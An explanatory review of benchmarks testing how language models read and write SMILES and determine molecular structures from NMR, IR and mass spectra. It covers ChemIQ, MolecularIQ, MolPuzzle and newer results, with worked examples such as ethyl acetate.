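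ChemIQ marks the two ends of each path with dummy atoms, placeholders without chemical meaning. Its canonical strings always start at one dummy atom, so a model can often work out the path length from the other's position in the text, after allowing for branches and rings, much as in FC1CC(I)CCC1. This shortcut fails for randomised strings, which can start anywhere. Runcie and colleagues conclude that the models may rely on rules of thumb about the text instead of reconstructing the whole molecule.

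That conclusion is reasonable, but the fall alone does not prove it. A model that does reconstruct the molecule could also make more mistakes on randomised strings, because they can have more awkward branches and are probably less common in training data.

A smaller naming test shows that the starting atom cannot be the only cause. Runcie and colleagues attached six different groups to a benzene ring and asked for the molecule's name. No dummy atom marked an end in either version of the string, yet o3-mini named 25 of 30 molecules from canonical strings and 9 of 30 from randomised ones. The order of the groups around the ring may be harder to follow in a randomised string.

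Atom mapping gives similar evidence. The semi-canonical strings start at a random atom but then follow the canonical rules, so the two strings for a molecule often contain identical stretches. A model can match those stretches as text, which may explain why o3-mini scored 62% on semi-canonical strings and 50% on fully randomised ones.

### GPT-5 in August 2025

These weaknesses soon faded on the simpler tasks. In August 2025, Nicholas Runcie tested OpenAI's new model GPT-5 on ChemIQ without tools and reported the results in *GPT-5 achieves state-of-the-art chemical intelligence*. GPT-5 scored 70.2% overall, about 14 points above the previous best. It made one mistake in the 108 shortest-path questions, half of which used randomised SMILES, and was nearly perfect at counting carbons, counting rings and solving the halogen puzzle.

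The four categories where GPT-5 scored nearly perfectly contain 246 of the 816 questions, so it must have answered a little under 60% of the rest correctly. The remaining questions cover atom mapping, naming, reaction prediction and NMR, and three of these four tasks require the model to write out a name or a structure.

The ChemIQ questions had been public for about three months by then, so some of them may have been in GPT-5's training data. A later test makes this an unlikely explanation for its shortest-path result. In *Molecular Representations for Large Language Models*, Runcie, Imrie and Deane (2026) asked GPT-5 for the shortest path between two halogens in each of 2,919 molecules that entered the PubChem database after the model's release. GPT-5 answered 92.2% correctly from SMILES, even at a low reasoning setting.

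### MolecularIQ

Bartmann, Schimunek and colleagues (2026), in *MolecularIQ*, built a larger and harder test of the same skills, with 5,111 questions on 849 molecules. It has three kinds of task:

- Counting: how many atoms, rings or other features of a given kind does the molecule have?
- Indexing: which atoms make up those features?
- Generation: write a molecule that has the requested features.

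For example, nicotinamide, a form of vitamin B3, is NC(=O)c1cccnc1 in SMILES. It has three atoms other than carbon and hydrogen, so the answer to the counting question is 3. If the heavy atoms are numbered from 0, the answer to the indexing question is 0, 2 and 7. A model is much less likely to guess the positions correctly than the count.

Bartmann and colleagues check answers symbolically, using RDKit, a free chemistry toolkit, to work out the correct answer from the molecular graph by fixed rules. In generation tasks, the program accepts any valid molecule that meets the request. No human or language model has to judge the answers, but the benchmark can only test features that a program can compute exactly.

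Bartmann and colleagues tested 38 models with downloadable weights, asking each question three times. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B came first with 47.5% at its highest reasoning setting, ahead of Qwen-3 235B with 39.2% and DeepSeek-R1 with 37.1%. The best model with special training in chemistry scored 8.7%. The table, based on the appendix of *MolecularIQ* (2026), shows where GPT-OSS 120B did well and badly.

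| What varies | Accuracy of GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|
| Number of requests in one question | one 61.5%, two 46.7%, three 36.8%, five 21.2% |
| Complexity of the molecule | low 55.2%, medium 44.0%, high 34.9% |
| Kind of feature, for single requests | composition 83.0%, hydrogen bonding and similar properties 68.1%, functional groups 61.1%, chemical types of rings and atoms 59.7%, synthesis and fragments 47.6%, bare connectivity 45.5% |

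The number of requests made the largest difference, partly because an answer counts only if every part is correct. If each request succeeded independently 61.5% of the time, a model would get all five right only 9% of the time (0.615⁵ ≈ 0.09). The actual figure was 21.2%. Some molecules are easier than others, and a model that can answer one question about an easy molecule can probably answer the rest, which alone would push the result above 9%. Bartmann and colleagues take results like this as a sign that making several requests together helps a model with each one. Their comparison of matched questions is better evidence, and it shows only a slight benefit.

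GPT-OSS 120B was weakest on bare connectivity, which includes fused rings, branch points and ring sizes. This suggests that the model still had trouble reconstructing molecules. But Bartmann and colleagues examined 300 reasoning traces from questions that no model had solved, and found that the models mostly handled basic SMILES reading and ring structure. They failed more often at recognising functional groups, working out stereochemistry and keeping track of several conditions. These traces come only from the hardest questions, so both findings can be true.

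GPT-OSS 120B scored 46.8% on counting and 42.5% on indexing. It could usually locate what it had counted, so most correct counts do not seem to have been lucky guesses.

Bartmann and colleagues also varied the strings, using randomised SMILES, kekulised SMILES and different ring-closure digits. Kekulised SMILES use capital letters and alternating double bonds for aromatic rings, so nicotinamide becomes NC(=O)C1=CC=CN=C1. Each change made all ten of the best models less accurate, and the researchers conclude that the models rely strongly on familiar patterns in the text. For example, some models identified aromatic rings by their lower-case letters, which kekulised strings don't have.

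In January 2026, the *MolecularIQ Leaderboard*, kept by ML-JKU, the research group behind the benchmark, listed the same 38 models with the same order at the top. GPT-5 and other closed models are missing, so 47.5% was not the limit of what models could do at the time. The group's earlier *ChemSets Leaderboard* allows a rough comparison of the two benchmarks' difficulty, since it lists GPT-OSS 120B at 65.6% on ChemIQ, not far below GPT-5's 70.2%.

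### How much of the difficulty is notation?

If a model's main problem is reading SMILES, software that reads the string for it should remove much of the difficulty. Runcie and colleagues tested this with OpenAI's o4-mini, whose ChemIQ score rose from 51.7% to 65.7% when it could run code. On the counting, path and mapping questions, the model almost always used RDKit to compute the answer directly. RDKit cannot name molecules, so for the naming questions the model used code to list the atoms and their properties, then worked out the name from the list. Its naming score rose from 17.5% to 27.5%, so reading the string was part of what made naming hard, but most names were still wrong.

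Changing the notation is a more direct test. Runcie, Imrie and Deane designed the MolJSON format, which lists every atom with a label and every bond as a pair of labels, so a model doesn't have to follow branches or match digits. For ethanol, it lists two carbons and an oxygen, then a bond between the carbons and a bond from one carbon to the oxygen.

They compared formats on tasks that need almost no chemistry. To test reading, they used the shortest-path questions about halogens. To test writing, they asked for any molecule with one fluorine, one chlorine and one bromine at given distances from each other, usually with specified rings as well. GPT-5 ran at a low reasoning setting without tools.

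| Format | Reading: shortest path | Writing: molecule to order |
|---|---|---|
| SMILES | 92.2% | 64.0% |
| IUPAC name | 82.7% | 76.3% |
| MolJSON | 98.5% | 95.3% |

Replacing SMILES with MolJSON cut the error rate from 7.8% to 1.5% in reading and from 36.0% to 4.7% in writing. Notation therefore caused most of the errors in both tasks, but by this time GPT-5 had far more trouble writing SMILES than reading it. It converted 92.3% of molecules correctly from SMILES to MolJSON, but only 48.3% from MolJSON to SMILES. The rest of its SMILES strings were wrong or invalid, even though the MolJSON listed every atom and bond.

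The best format depends on the task, however. *Rethinking Molecular Text Representations for LLMs* (Raja, Morris and Chai, 2026) compared nine formats on eight tasks with 16 models. Explicit lists of atoms and bonds worked best for tasks such as telling isomers apart. GPT-5.4-Mini, for instance, counted hydrogen-bonding atoms with 98% accuracy from an explicit list called CML and 81% from SMILES. But when the models wrote molecules from descriptions in words, SMILES and IUPAC names worked best. The molecules that GPT-5.4-Mini wrote in SMILES had an average Tanimoto similarity of 0.61 to the correct ones, compared with 0.30 for those in MolJSON.

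Differences between the tasks may explain why this seems to contradict the results of Runcie, Imrie and Deane. The descriptions often contain parts of systematic names, so familiarity with chemical text helps, whereas the halogen task depends mainly on keeping track of atoms and bonds. Runcie, Imrie and Deane also gave the models a fixed template for MolJSON, which may have prevented formatting errors.

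Training can also help models connect strings to structures. *Back to Basics* (2026) describes exercises in which models translate in both directions between canonical SMILES and lists of connected atoms. But specialised training can leave a model poor at other formats. Raja and colleagues found that ChemDFM-R, a chemistry model, wrote valid SMILES 97.6% of the time but produced no valid molecules in MolJSON or CML.

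Models from early 2025 had serious trouble reading SMILES, but GPT-5 had only minor trouble with molecules of ordinary size. GPT-5 at its low setting still had serious trouble writing SMILES. In November 2026, Hu and colleagues still called SMILES the main bottleneck, based on models from 2025. None of these tests includes the largest models of late 2026, so it is unknown how much of the writing problem remains.

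## Working out a structure from spectra, stage by stage

Unlike a SMILES string, which already contains the structure, spectra give only indirect evidence, so the solver has to work out the structure. The stages are easiest to see in a molecule small enough to solve by hand.

### From a formula to one structure

An unknown liquid has the formula C4H8O2 and absorbs infrared light somewhat above 1,700 cm⁻¹. Its carbon NMR spectrum has lines at 14, 21, 60 and 171 ppm. Its proton NMR spectrum has signals at δ 1.3 (3H, t), 1.9 (3H, s) and 4.1 (2H, q).

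1. The formula has one degree of unsaturation, so the molecule contains one ring or one double bond. The infrared absorption and the carbon line at 171 ppm both point to a carbonyl group, a carbon with a double bond to oxygen (C=O). This uses up the one degree, so the rest of the molecule has only single bonds and no rings.
2. The proton signals account for 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 hydrogens, which is all of them. A triplet of three hydrogens and a quartet of two fit a CH3 next to a CH2, so the molecule contains an ethyl group, CH3CH2. The singlet comes from a CH3 whose neighbour carries no hydrogen.
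3. The carbonyl, ethyl and methyl groups together contain four carbons, eight hydrogens and one oxygen. The formula has two oxygens, so one oxygen atom is left over.
4. The ethyl and methyl groups each form one bond to the rest of the molecule, so they must be its ends. The carbonyl group and the oxygen atom each form two bonds, so they lie in between. Only two orders are possible: CH3CH2–O–C(=O)–CH3, which is ethyl acetate, and CH3CH2–C(=O)–O–CH3, which is methyl propanoate.

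Both candidates contain every fragment, and only the chemical shifts can distinguish them, as in the LibreTexts exercise. The table compares the shifts of ethyl acetate with typical values for methyl propanoate.

| Fragment | Ethyl acetate, proton | Methyl propanoate, proton | Ethyl acetate, carbon | Methyl propanoate, carbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CH3 of the ethyl group | 1.3 | 1.1 | 14 | 9 |
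| CH2 of the ethyl group | 4.1 | 2.3 | 60 | 28 |
| Lone CH3 | 1.9 | 3.7 | 21 | 52 |
| C=O | – | – | 171 | 175 |

In the unknown, the quartet is at 4.1 ppm, so the CH2 is next to the single-bonded oxygen and the compound is ethyl acetate. The carbon lines also fit ethyl acetate. The CH2 line is much more useful than the carbonyl line for telling the two candidates apart, because their CH2 lines differ by 32 ppm and their carbonyl lines by only 4 ppm.

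The mass spectrum also helps distinguish ethyl acetate, which gives a peak at 43, from methyl propanoate, which would lose OCH3 (mass 31) and give a peak at 57.

A solver who chose methyl propanoate would still have answered every question about fragments correctly, because that molecule also contains a carbonyl group, an ethyl group and a lone CH3. A test limited to identifying groups therefore doesn't show whether a model can determine structures.

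### Why larger molecules are harder

The number of structures that fit a formula rises steeply with the number of atoms, even for alkanes, which contain only carbon and hydrogen and have no rings or multiple bonds.

| Formula | Possible structures |
|---|---|
| C4H10 | 2 |
| C6H14 | 5 |
| C10H22 | 75 |
| C15H32 | 4,347 |
| C20H42 | 366,319 |
| C30H62 | 4,111,846,763 |

These counts ignore stereochemistry and can be computed with a method that Henry Henze and Charles Blair published in 1931. Other elements, rings and double bonds increase the number of isomers further. C4H10 has two isomers, but C4H10O has seven (four alcohols and three ethers), and C4H8O2 has dozens. *Boosting LLM's Molecular Structure Elucidation with Knowledge Enhanced Tree Search Reasoning* (Zhuang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of about 10⁶⁰ molecules across all formulas.

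There are too many possible structures to check one at a time, so the solver has to use the data to exclude most of them without listing them. The molecular formula excludes a large share. According to *Pushing the limits of one-dimensional NMR spectroscopy for automated structure elucidation* (2025), finding a structure from 1D NMR without the formula is intractable for all but the smallest molecules.

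The right structure also has to fit all the data at once. *MolQuest* (2026), a benchmark in which models can request further measurements, treats structure determination as a constraint satisfaction problem, a search for an answer that meets every condition on a list. For the unknown above, six isomers of C4H8O2 are carboxylic acids or esters, and each piece of evidence alone leaves more than one of them possible.

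| Evidence | Acids and esters that fit |
|---|---|
| Infrared absorption of a C=O group | All six |
| No infrared absorption of an O–H group | Ethyl acetate, methyl propanoate, propyl formate, isopropyl formate |
| Four carbon lines | Ethyl acetate, methyl propanoate, propyl formate, butanoic acid |
| A signal of two hydrogens near 4.1 ppm | Ethyl acetate, propyl formate |
| A triplet, a quartet and a singlet | Ethyl acetate, methyl propanoate |

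Only ethyl acetate appears in every row. A solver who stops after checking most of the evidence can end up with a plausible but wrong molecule. Zhuang and colleagues describe such a mistake with thiophene, an aromatic ring of four carbons and one sulfur. Language models often identify a sulfur atom and at most four aromatic carbons in the unknown, yet propose benzene, which needs six.

Errors also build up over a long solution. If each step independently has a 90% chance of being correct, the chance that every step is correct falls from 59% for five steps to 35% for ten (0.9¹⁰).

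Errors cluster in the harder molecules, so real steps are not independent. If a solver gets 99% of steps right on half of the molecules and 81% on the other half, the average is still 90%, but the solver now completes about 51% of the ten-step chains, because nearly all the easy ones succeed. One mistake can also lead to others. Someone who attributes the degree of unsaturation in C4H8O2 to a ring will then look for the wrong fragments. These later mistakes make a wrong solution worse, but they do not reduce the number of fully correct ones.

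Checking can raise the success rate. If the solver notices half of all wrong steps and redoes them with the usual 90% accuracy, each step is right 94.5% of the time and the whole chain 57% of the time. Checking suits structure determination because the data overlap. For example, a solver who has settled on methyl propanoate can predict its spectrum and compare it with the measured one. The predicted quartet is at 2.3 ppm but the measured one is at 4.1 ppm, which shows there is an error.

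*Multi-Agent Closed-Loop Reasoning for Organic Structure Elucidation from Multimodal Spectra* (Xue, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) automates this loop with MACROS, a specialised system trained on more than 100 million pairs of spectra and molecules. One part drafts structures, another simulates each draft's spectrum and compares it with the given spectrum, and a third revises the best drafts. The simulated proton shifts are off by 0.16 ppm on average, less than a tenth of the 1.8 ppm that separates the two quartets above.

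On four datasets from outside sources, revision brought the answers closer to the right structures:

| Dataset | Similarity of first draft | Similarity after revision |
|---|---|---|
| QM9S | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| SimPubChem | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| NMRMIND | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| NMRGym | 0.47 | 0.64 |

These are average similarities, so they don't show how many wrong answers became right. The check is also far from perfect, since MACROS ranked the true structure in the top 10% of its candidates in only 31% of cases.

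Checking can also find the correct structure only if it is among the candidates. *Towards Reasonable Molecular Structure Elucidation from Infrared Spectroscopy with Chemical Feedback* (2026) describes a related limit in training, where feedback may not teach the model enough if its candidates never include the correct structure.

### MolPuzzle in 2024

*Can LLMs Solve Molecule Puzzles?* (Guo, Nan and colleagues, 2024) introduces MolPuzzle, which tests language models on this whole process. Its 217 puzzles use molecules from *Organic Structures from Spectra*, a textbook whose exercises typically take a student 10 to 15 minutes each. Each puzzle gives the molecular formula and images of four spectra: infrared, mass, proton NMR and carbon NMR. Guo and colleagues took some spectra from public databases and simulated others.

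The benchmark also has more than 23,000 short questions, which test three stages of a solution separately:

- Molecule understanding uses only the formula. A model has to judge, for example, whether the compound could contain an aromatic ring, or calculate its degree of unsaturation.
- Spectrum interpretation uses the images. A typical question is what an infrared absorption between 3,200 and 3,600 cm⁻¹ suggests.
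- Molecule construction uses NMR data to choose fragments and join them. Language models first generated the pools of fragments. When two doctoral candidates checked 50 examples, only about two thirds of the pools were correct, so the chemists corrected the pools by hand.

The table gives results for GPT-4o, the best model in the 2024 tests, and for six doctoral candidates in chemistry. Most scores are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of actual positives it finds. Calculating unsaturation is scored by accuracy instead.

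| Stage | Task | GPT-4o | Doctoral candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Saturated or unsaturated? | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Understanding | Aromatic rings | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Understanding | Functional groups | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Understanding | Calculating unsaturation | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Interpretation | Infrared | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Interpretation | Mass | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Interpretation | Proton NMR | 0.62 | 0.76 |
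| Interpretation | Carbon NMR | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Construction | Proton NMR | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Construction | Carbon NMR | 0.51 | 0.73 |

In the first stage, GPT-4o miscalculated the degree of unsaturation a third of the time, although the calculation takes only a short formula. Claude 3 Opus scored 0.86 on the same task. Guo and colleagues overlook GPT-4o's errors on this task when they call its performance in the first stage nearly perfect.

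In the second stage, GPT-4o answered 86% of the proton NMR questions correctly, but its F1 score was only 0.62. Such a gap can arise when the answer to most questions is "no", because a model that misses many of the groups present still gets most answers right.

GPT-4o identified the exact molecule in 1.4% of whole puzzles, or about three of the 217. Claude 3 Opus did so in 1.3% and Gemini Pro in none. The doctoral candidates scored 66.7%.

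The human figure is a rough estimate. Each of the six students had 20 minutes to solve one complete puzzle, and four succeeded, giving 66.7%. A small-sample 95% confidence interval runs from about 22% to 96%. The conditions also differed, since the students drew their structures by hand while GPT-4o had to write SMILES. But even the lower end of the interval is far above 1.4%, so the students were clearly better than the models of the time.

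GPT-4o's wrong answers were all valid molecules, and Guo and colleagues suggest that some might still be useful as hypotheses. They cite an average Tanimoto similarity of 0.43 to the correct structures. This figure uses MACCS keys, a checklist of 166 common features, many of which unrelated small molecules share. With Morgan fingerprints, which describe each atom's surroundings in more detail, the average was 0.23, compared with 0.81 for the students.

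The stage scores also allow a rough test of how errors combine. If an F1 score were the chance of reading a spectrum correctly, and the four readings were independent, GPT-4o would read all four correctly 16% of the time and the students 32% of the time. GPT-4o actually solved fewer whole puzzles than this (1.4%), while the students solved more (66.7%). F1 is not a probability, and six puzzles is a very small sample, but these results are what one would expect if the students used one spectrum to correct their reading of another and GPT-4o failed further puzzles when assembling the structure.

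The assembly procedure left little room for correction. GPT-4o received a pool of fragments, a description of the NMR data, the formula and the degree of unsaturation. It chose a starting fragment, whose atoms and unsaturation were then subtracted from the totals, and added more fragments for up to five rounds. RDKit checked that each result was a valid molecule. If several were valid, GPT-4o ranked them by how well they matched the NMR data.

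A model assembling ethyl acetate this way might start with the carbonyl group. Subtracting CO from C4H8O2 leaves C3H8O. If the model then attaches the ethyl group directly to the carbonyl, CH3O remains, and adding it completes the molecule. The formula and unsaturation are right and RDKit accepts the structure, but the molecule is methyl propanoate. The model went wrong when it attached the ethyl group, and the procedure has no step for removing a fragment.

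Guo and colleagues had chemists review GPT-4o's intermediate steps, and the most common problem was that errors accumulated. The model could often choose the first fragment correctly if the structure was simple, but it later chose fragments that did not fit all the NMR data. In one example, the target has four distinct types of non-aromatic hydrogen, but the molecule GPT-4o built has groups of three, three and one hydrogens.

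### Misread images and wrong assemblies

A wrong final structure can come from misreading the spectra or from combining correct readings badly. The chemists who examined GPT-4o's written answers split the last stage into extracting information from the spectrum, deducing structural features from that information, and assembling the features into a molecule. They judged GPT-4o good at the deduction and moderately good at assembling simple molecules. It had the most trouble extracting information from NMR images.

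NMR images are hard to read because the peaks within a signal can be very close together. In the quartet of an ethyl group, they are typically about 7 hertz apart, which is less than 0.02 ppm on a common 400-megahertz instrument. If an image shows a range of 10 ppm across 1,000 pixels, neighbouring peaks are fewer than two pixels apart. The quartet can then look like a single thick line, and the model loses the evidence that the CH2 group is next to a CH3.

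Chemistry exams test more broadly how well models read images. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on Multimodal Chemistry Olympiad Exams*, Cui, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested 40 models on 473 multiple-choice questions with images from the US National Chemistry Olympiad. The images include tables, charts, molecular structures and laboratory apparatus. Each question had four options, and the models were given no worked examples.

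| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.0% |
| o3 | 90.2% |
| Intern-S1, the best open model | 58.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 57.2% |
| GPT-4o | 48.6% |

GPT-4o was especially weak on charts, the type of image most like a spectrum. It scored about 32% on charts in one set of exams and 47% in the other, compared with 57–59% on molecular structures. GPT-5 scored at least 85% on charts.

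These scores depend on both reading and chemical knowledge, so Cui and colleagues also tested the models without the images. o4-mini lost 36 percentage points on the local exams and 41 on the national ones, which means it had relied heavily on the images. GPT-4.1-mini lost only 9 and 16 points. The small open model Qwen2.5-VL-3B gained 2.4 points on the local exams, although such a small change may be noise.

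*AI vs. the Olympiad*, a blog post about the study, attributes such gains to irrelevant visual details that distract smaller models. When a model loses little accuracy without the image, it may be because it couldn't solve the questions with the image. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy on the local exams rose by 26 points when it received the same images and an instruction to reason in writing, so poor vision was not its only problem.

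The exam results support the view that GPT-4o read scientific images badly, and they show that the best models of 2025 read them much better. However, exam charts rarely depend on details two pixels wide, so these results don't establish that GPT-5 could read a proton NMR spectrum from an image.

The best evidence about assembly comes from tests that remove most of the image reading. Zhuang and colleagues used 216 of the MolPuzzle molecules. They gave the models the proton and carbon NMR data as text and the infrared spectrum as an image, and left out the mass spectrum. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o now solved 27.8% of the puzzles, about 60 molecules instead of three.

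This improvement can't all be attributed to text input, because Zhuang and colleagues also let the model propose a whole molecule after written reasoning, instead of making it add fragments under fixed rules. But the result shows that the original 1.4% depended on more than GPT-4o's chemical reasoning.

It also shows that reading images was not the only obstacle, since GPT-4o still failed on 72% of the molecules. Only 48.6% of its answers had the right molecular formula. The prompt gave the formula as text, so misread images can't explain the wrong formulas. The reasoning model o1 got the formula right in 90.3% of its answers and the whole structure in 74.1%.

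The original MolPuzzle paper has similar evidence, although it is harder to interpret. According to its appendix, the questions in the construction stage came with verified NMR data from a prediction program, and GPT-4o still scored only about 0.5. But the chemists who analyzed the errors counted image reading as part of this stage, so it is unclear how much of it the questions still required.

Other researchers have deliberately separated reading spectra from reasoning about them. The review *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2025) describes a two-step method in which a model first turns each image into a written list of peaks, and a language model then proposes a structure from the lists. It also reports that models can pick out single features of a plot but do much worse when a task requires spatial reasoning. *SpectraLLM* (2025) tested models that take images and got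 better results from text.

Several newer tests don't use images. *SpecX* (2026) gives general models only text versions of the spectra, and Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7 found its simpler test structures on every attempt from 1D NMR and mass data. A high score on such a test is weak evidence that a model could start from the picture of a spectrum in a paper or on an instrument's screen.

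### Later models on MolPuzzle

The newest scores come from *Exploit More, Explore Smarter for Budget-Constrained Agentic Search* (Fang and Wang, August 2026). Fang and Wang used the same 216 molecules and K-MSE, the test framework of Zhuang and colleagues. The table compares each model's result from ordinary chain-of-thought prompting with its result when it could revise its answers, guided by a separate scoring program.

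| Model | Published | Exact match, prompting only | Exact match, guided revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | June 2025 | 1.4% | 11.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | June 2025 | 3.7% | 27.3% |
| GPT-4o | June 2025 | 27.8% | 57.8% |
| o1 | June 2025 | 74.1% | 78.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | August 2026 | 79.8% | 91.0% |

In K-MSE, the model proposes a complete molecule, criticises it and writes a new version. A small neural network, trained on pairs of molecules and NMR spectra, scores how well each version fits the data. The program uses the scores to choose which version the model revises next, and returns the highest-scoring one at the end. The model also receives descriptions of common fragments from a library of 593, which are meant to prevent mistakes like the one with thiophene.

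The separate scorer matters because models judged their own answers badly. When Zhuang and colleagues had a language model do the scoring in tests with GPT-4o mini, it gave nearly every answer a high score, and its scores had almost no correlation (0.03) with how similar the answers were to the correct molecules. The trained scorer reached a correlation of 0.53. Asking GPT-4o to refine its answers without outside help lowered its result slightly, from 27.8% to 25.0%, a difference of six molecules.

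The models also had trouble interpreting the structures they had proposed. Zhuang and colleagues found that criticism worked poorly when a model had only its own text, so they also gave it a drawing and the formula of the proposed molecule. This fits the difficulties with SMILES that Runcie and colleagues found in models of the same period.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved about 24 more molecules with guided revision. Fang and Wang's new rule for choosing which answer to revise accounts for little of this gain, because the original K-MSE rule already reached 89.8%. The new rule also relies on a scorer that, as Fang and Wang point out, can give a high score to a wrong isomer with a similar NMR spectrum.

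Progress from o1 to Claude Sonnet 4.6 looks modest when the models receive only a prompt. Their scores differ by 5.7 points, and each has a margin of error of more than 5 points. Sonnet 4.6 was not Anthropic's strongest model by August 2026, so its score probably understates what the best models could do by then.

The original task gave all four spectra as images, and none of these later results repeats it, so the 1.4% and 79.8% scores come from different tasks. Comparing GPT-4o with Sonnet 4.6 under K-MSE is fairer, and still shows a rise from 27.8% to 79.8%. Some of that rise could reflect familiarity with the material, since the molecules come from a well-known textbook and the puzzles have been public since 2024.

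MolPuzzle has little room left to separate strong models. A model that scores 91% leaves only about 20 of the 216 molecules unsolved, and a few ambiguous or faulty puzzles among them could change which model ranks first.

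## Structure determination from NMR data

Several newer tests rely almost entirely on NMR data. To solve these problems, the solver has to think of the right structure and then recognize that it fits the data better than its isomers do. A single accuracy figure combines these two abilities, but some of the tests allow a rough separation.

### Checking a structure signal by signal

A chemical shift depends mainly on the few atoms around a nucleus. This suits a model that reasons in text, because it can go through a proposed structure atom by atom, predict each signal in writing, and compare it with the peak list. A mismatch shows which part of the structure is wrong. *Enhancing molecular structure elucidation with reasoning-capable LLMs* (Priessner, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a CH2 group with predicted signals at 2.7 ppm for hydrogen and 32 ppm for carbon. If the measured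 signals are at 3.5 and 45 ppm, the group is probably next to an electron-attracting atom, such as oxygen or nitrogen, and not in a plain carbon chain.

The number of signals can also help distinguish isomers. Anthraquinone and phenanthrenequinone share the formula C14H8O2, and both have three fused rings and two carbonyl groups. Because anthraquinone is highly symmetrical, its 14 carbons give only four lines and its eight hydrogens give two signals. Phenanthrenequinone gives seven carbon lines and four proton signals. *NMR Elucidation as an Agentic Search Problem, Not a Modeling Problem* (Espejo Morales, Hinz and colleagues, 2026) includes part of a reasoning trace in which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 compares the two molecules in this way.

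Such checks only work if the model predicts shifts accurately, which Kamber tested on 20 published compounds. Claude Opus 4.7 was off by an average of 0.079 ppm for hydrogen and 1.37 ppm for carbon, compared with 1.48 ppm for carbon from MestReNova, a standard NMR program. These errors are far smaller than the gaps between the CH2 signals of ethyl acetate and methyl propanoate.

Predictions are less reliable for some signals. Every tool in Kamber's test predicted slightly low shifts for carbonyl carbons, so agreement between two tools would not reveal the error. Shifts for hydrogens on nitrogen were also difficult to predict. In one family of compounds, these hydrogens appeared between 6.8 and 7.9 ppm, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted shifts between 10 and 13 ppm.

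### ChemIQ's simulated spectra

ChemIQ has 96 NMR questions, each of which includes the molecular formula. For 46 small molecules, with up to ten heavy atoms, the model receives 1D proton and carbon data. For 50 larger ones, with up to 30 heavy atoms, it also receives COSY, HSQC and HMBC data. The table shows how many questions each model solved in Runcie and colleagues' 2025 evaluation, with reasoning models at their highest settings.

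| Model | Small molecules, 1D data (of 46) | Larger molecules, 1D and 2D data (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no reasoning | 9 (20%) | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3, no reasoning | 12 (26%) | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning off | 14 (30%) | 0 |
| o3-mini | 34 (74%) | 3 (6%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35 (76%) | 2 (4%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39 (85%) | 10 (20%) |

Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 43 of the small molecules with a somewhat smaller reasoning allowance. This result is at the top of the 73% to 94% range that Runcie and colleagues report for reasoning models.

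The low scores in the last column don't mean that 2D data made the problems harder. The molecules were also much larger, and 2D data are what a chemist would ask for in order to solve them. The largest one that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved has 25 heavy atoms and the formula C19H19N3O3. Its SMILES is CCCN1C(=O)c2ccccc2N(CC(=O)Nc3ccccc3)C1=O. A few of the HMBC peaks are enough to show how the central part fits together:

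- The first CH2 of the propyl chain, at 3.85 ppm, links to carbons at 161.4 and 152.5. These are the two carbonyl groups on either side of the nitrogen that carries the chain.
- A hydrogen on a benzene ring, at 7.63 ppm, also links to the carbon at 161.4, so that carbonyl group is attached to the benzene ring.
- An isolated CH2 group, at 4.66 ppm, links to the carbon at 152.5, which places it on the other nitrogen of the central ring. It also links to a carbon at 169.1, the carbonyl group of the side chain.

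In the published summary of its reasoning, Gemini identifies the propyl chain, the benzene rings and the importance of the isolated CH2 group. It then considers several wrong ring systems and reaches the answer after "a lot of trial and error". In a simpler problem, o3-mini first assigned a carbon signal to a carboxylic acid, then rejected that assignment because the formula ruled it out. The summaries suggest that both models rejected candidates as well as proposing them.

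In August 2025, GPT-5 solved only 3 of the 50 larger problems, according to *GPT-5 achieves state-of-the-art chemical intelligence*. Its much improved ability to read SMILES did not help. Difficulty writing SMILES, which was evident in the later MolJSON tests, may still have held it back.

Missing answers also lowered some scores. In the preprint, o3-mini at its highest setting gave no response to nine of the larger problems, even after repeated attempts. Runcie and colleagues suspect that it ran out of space for its reasoning.

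The simulated data are easier to use than real spectra in two ways. The carbon list gives the number of carbons behind each line, which a routine carbon spectrum does not reliably show, and the lists contain no peaks from solvents or impurities.

### Claude Opus 4.7 on 15 published compounds

In Kamber's June 2026 test, Claude Opus 4.7 received measured 1D NMR peak lists and high-resolution mass data for 15 published compounds. It had three attempts at each compound and could propose up to three ranked structures per attempt. Kamber ignored stereochemistry.

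Eight of the compounds had simpler structures, and Opus 4.7 identified them correctly in all 24 attempts. For the other seven, which had denser structures such as fused rings or two rings sharing a single atom, Kamber also provided the SMILES of the starting material. Opus 4.7 identified these correctly in 18 of 21 attempts. It got four compounds right in all three attempts and the other three right in two.

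This is a strong result for a general model working from routine data, since dedicated programs for structure determination usually need 2D spectra. But the two groups should not be combined into a success rate of 42 out of 45, because Kamber gave the starting material as a hint for the denser compounds, explaining that accurate prediction required it. He gives no scores for these seven compounds without the hint. Opus 4.7's success rate from spectra alone could be as low as 24 of 45 attempts, or 53%, if every attempt on those seven would have failed without it.

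It is also unclear what counted as a success. Kamber writes that the model "recovered the published target", but doesn't say that the target had to be ranked first. The safest reading is that the target could be any of the three candidates. In that case, the test shows that Opus 4.7 could generate the right structure, but a chemist might still have to pick it from the three.

The starting material is a realistic hint, because chemists normally know what they put into a reaction, but it can also reveal a lot. Hu, Tubb and colleagues at Stanford measured this in *Context-Aware Automated NMR Structure Elucidation* (2026), using a specialised model and about 200,000 test molecules. Adding the compounds from one reaction step earlier raised the share of correct first answers from 38.9% to 85.4%. They also trained a version that received these compounds but no spectra. The table shows how often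 the right structure was among 15 predictions.

| Information given to the Stanford model | Right structure among 15 predictions |
|---|---|
| NMR only | 60.4% |
| Compounds from one step earlier only | 86.4% |
| Both | 95.4% |

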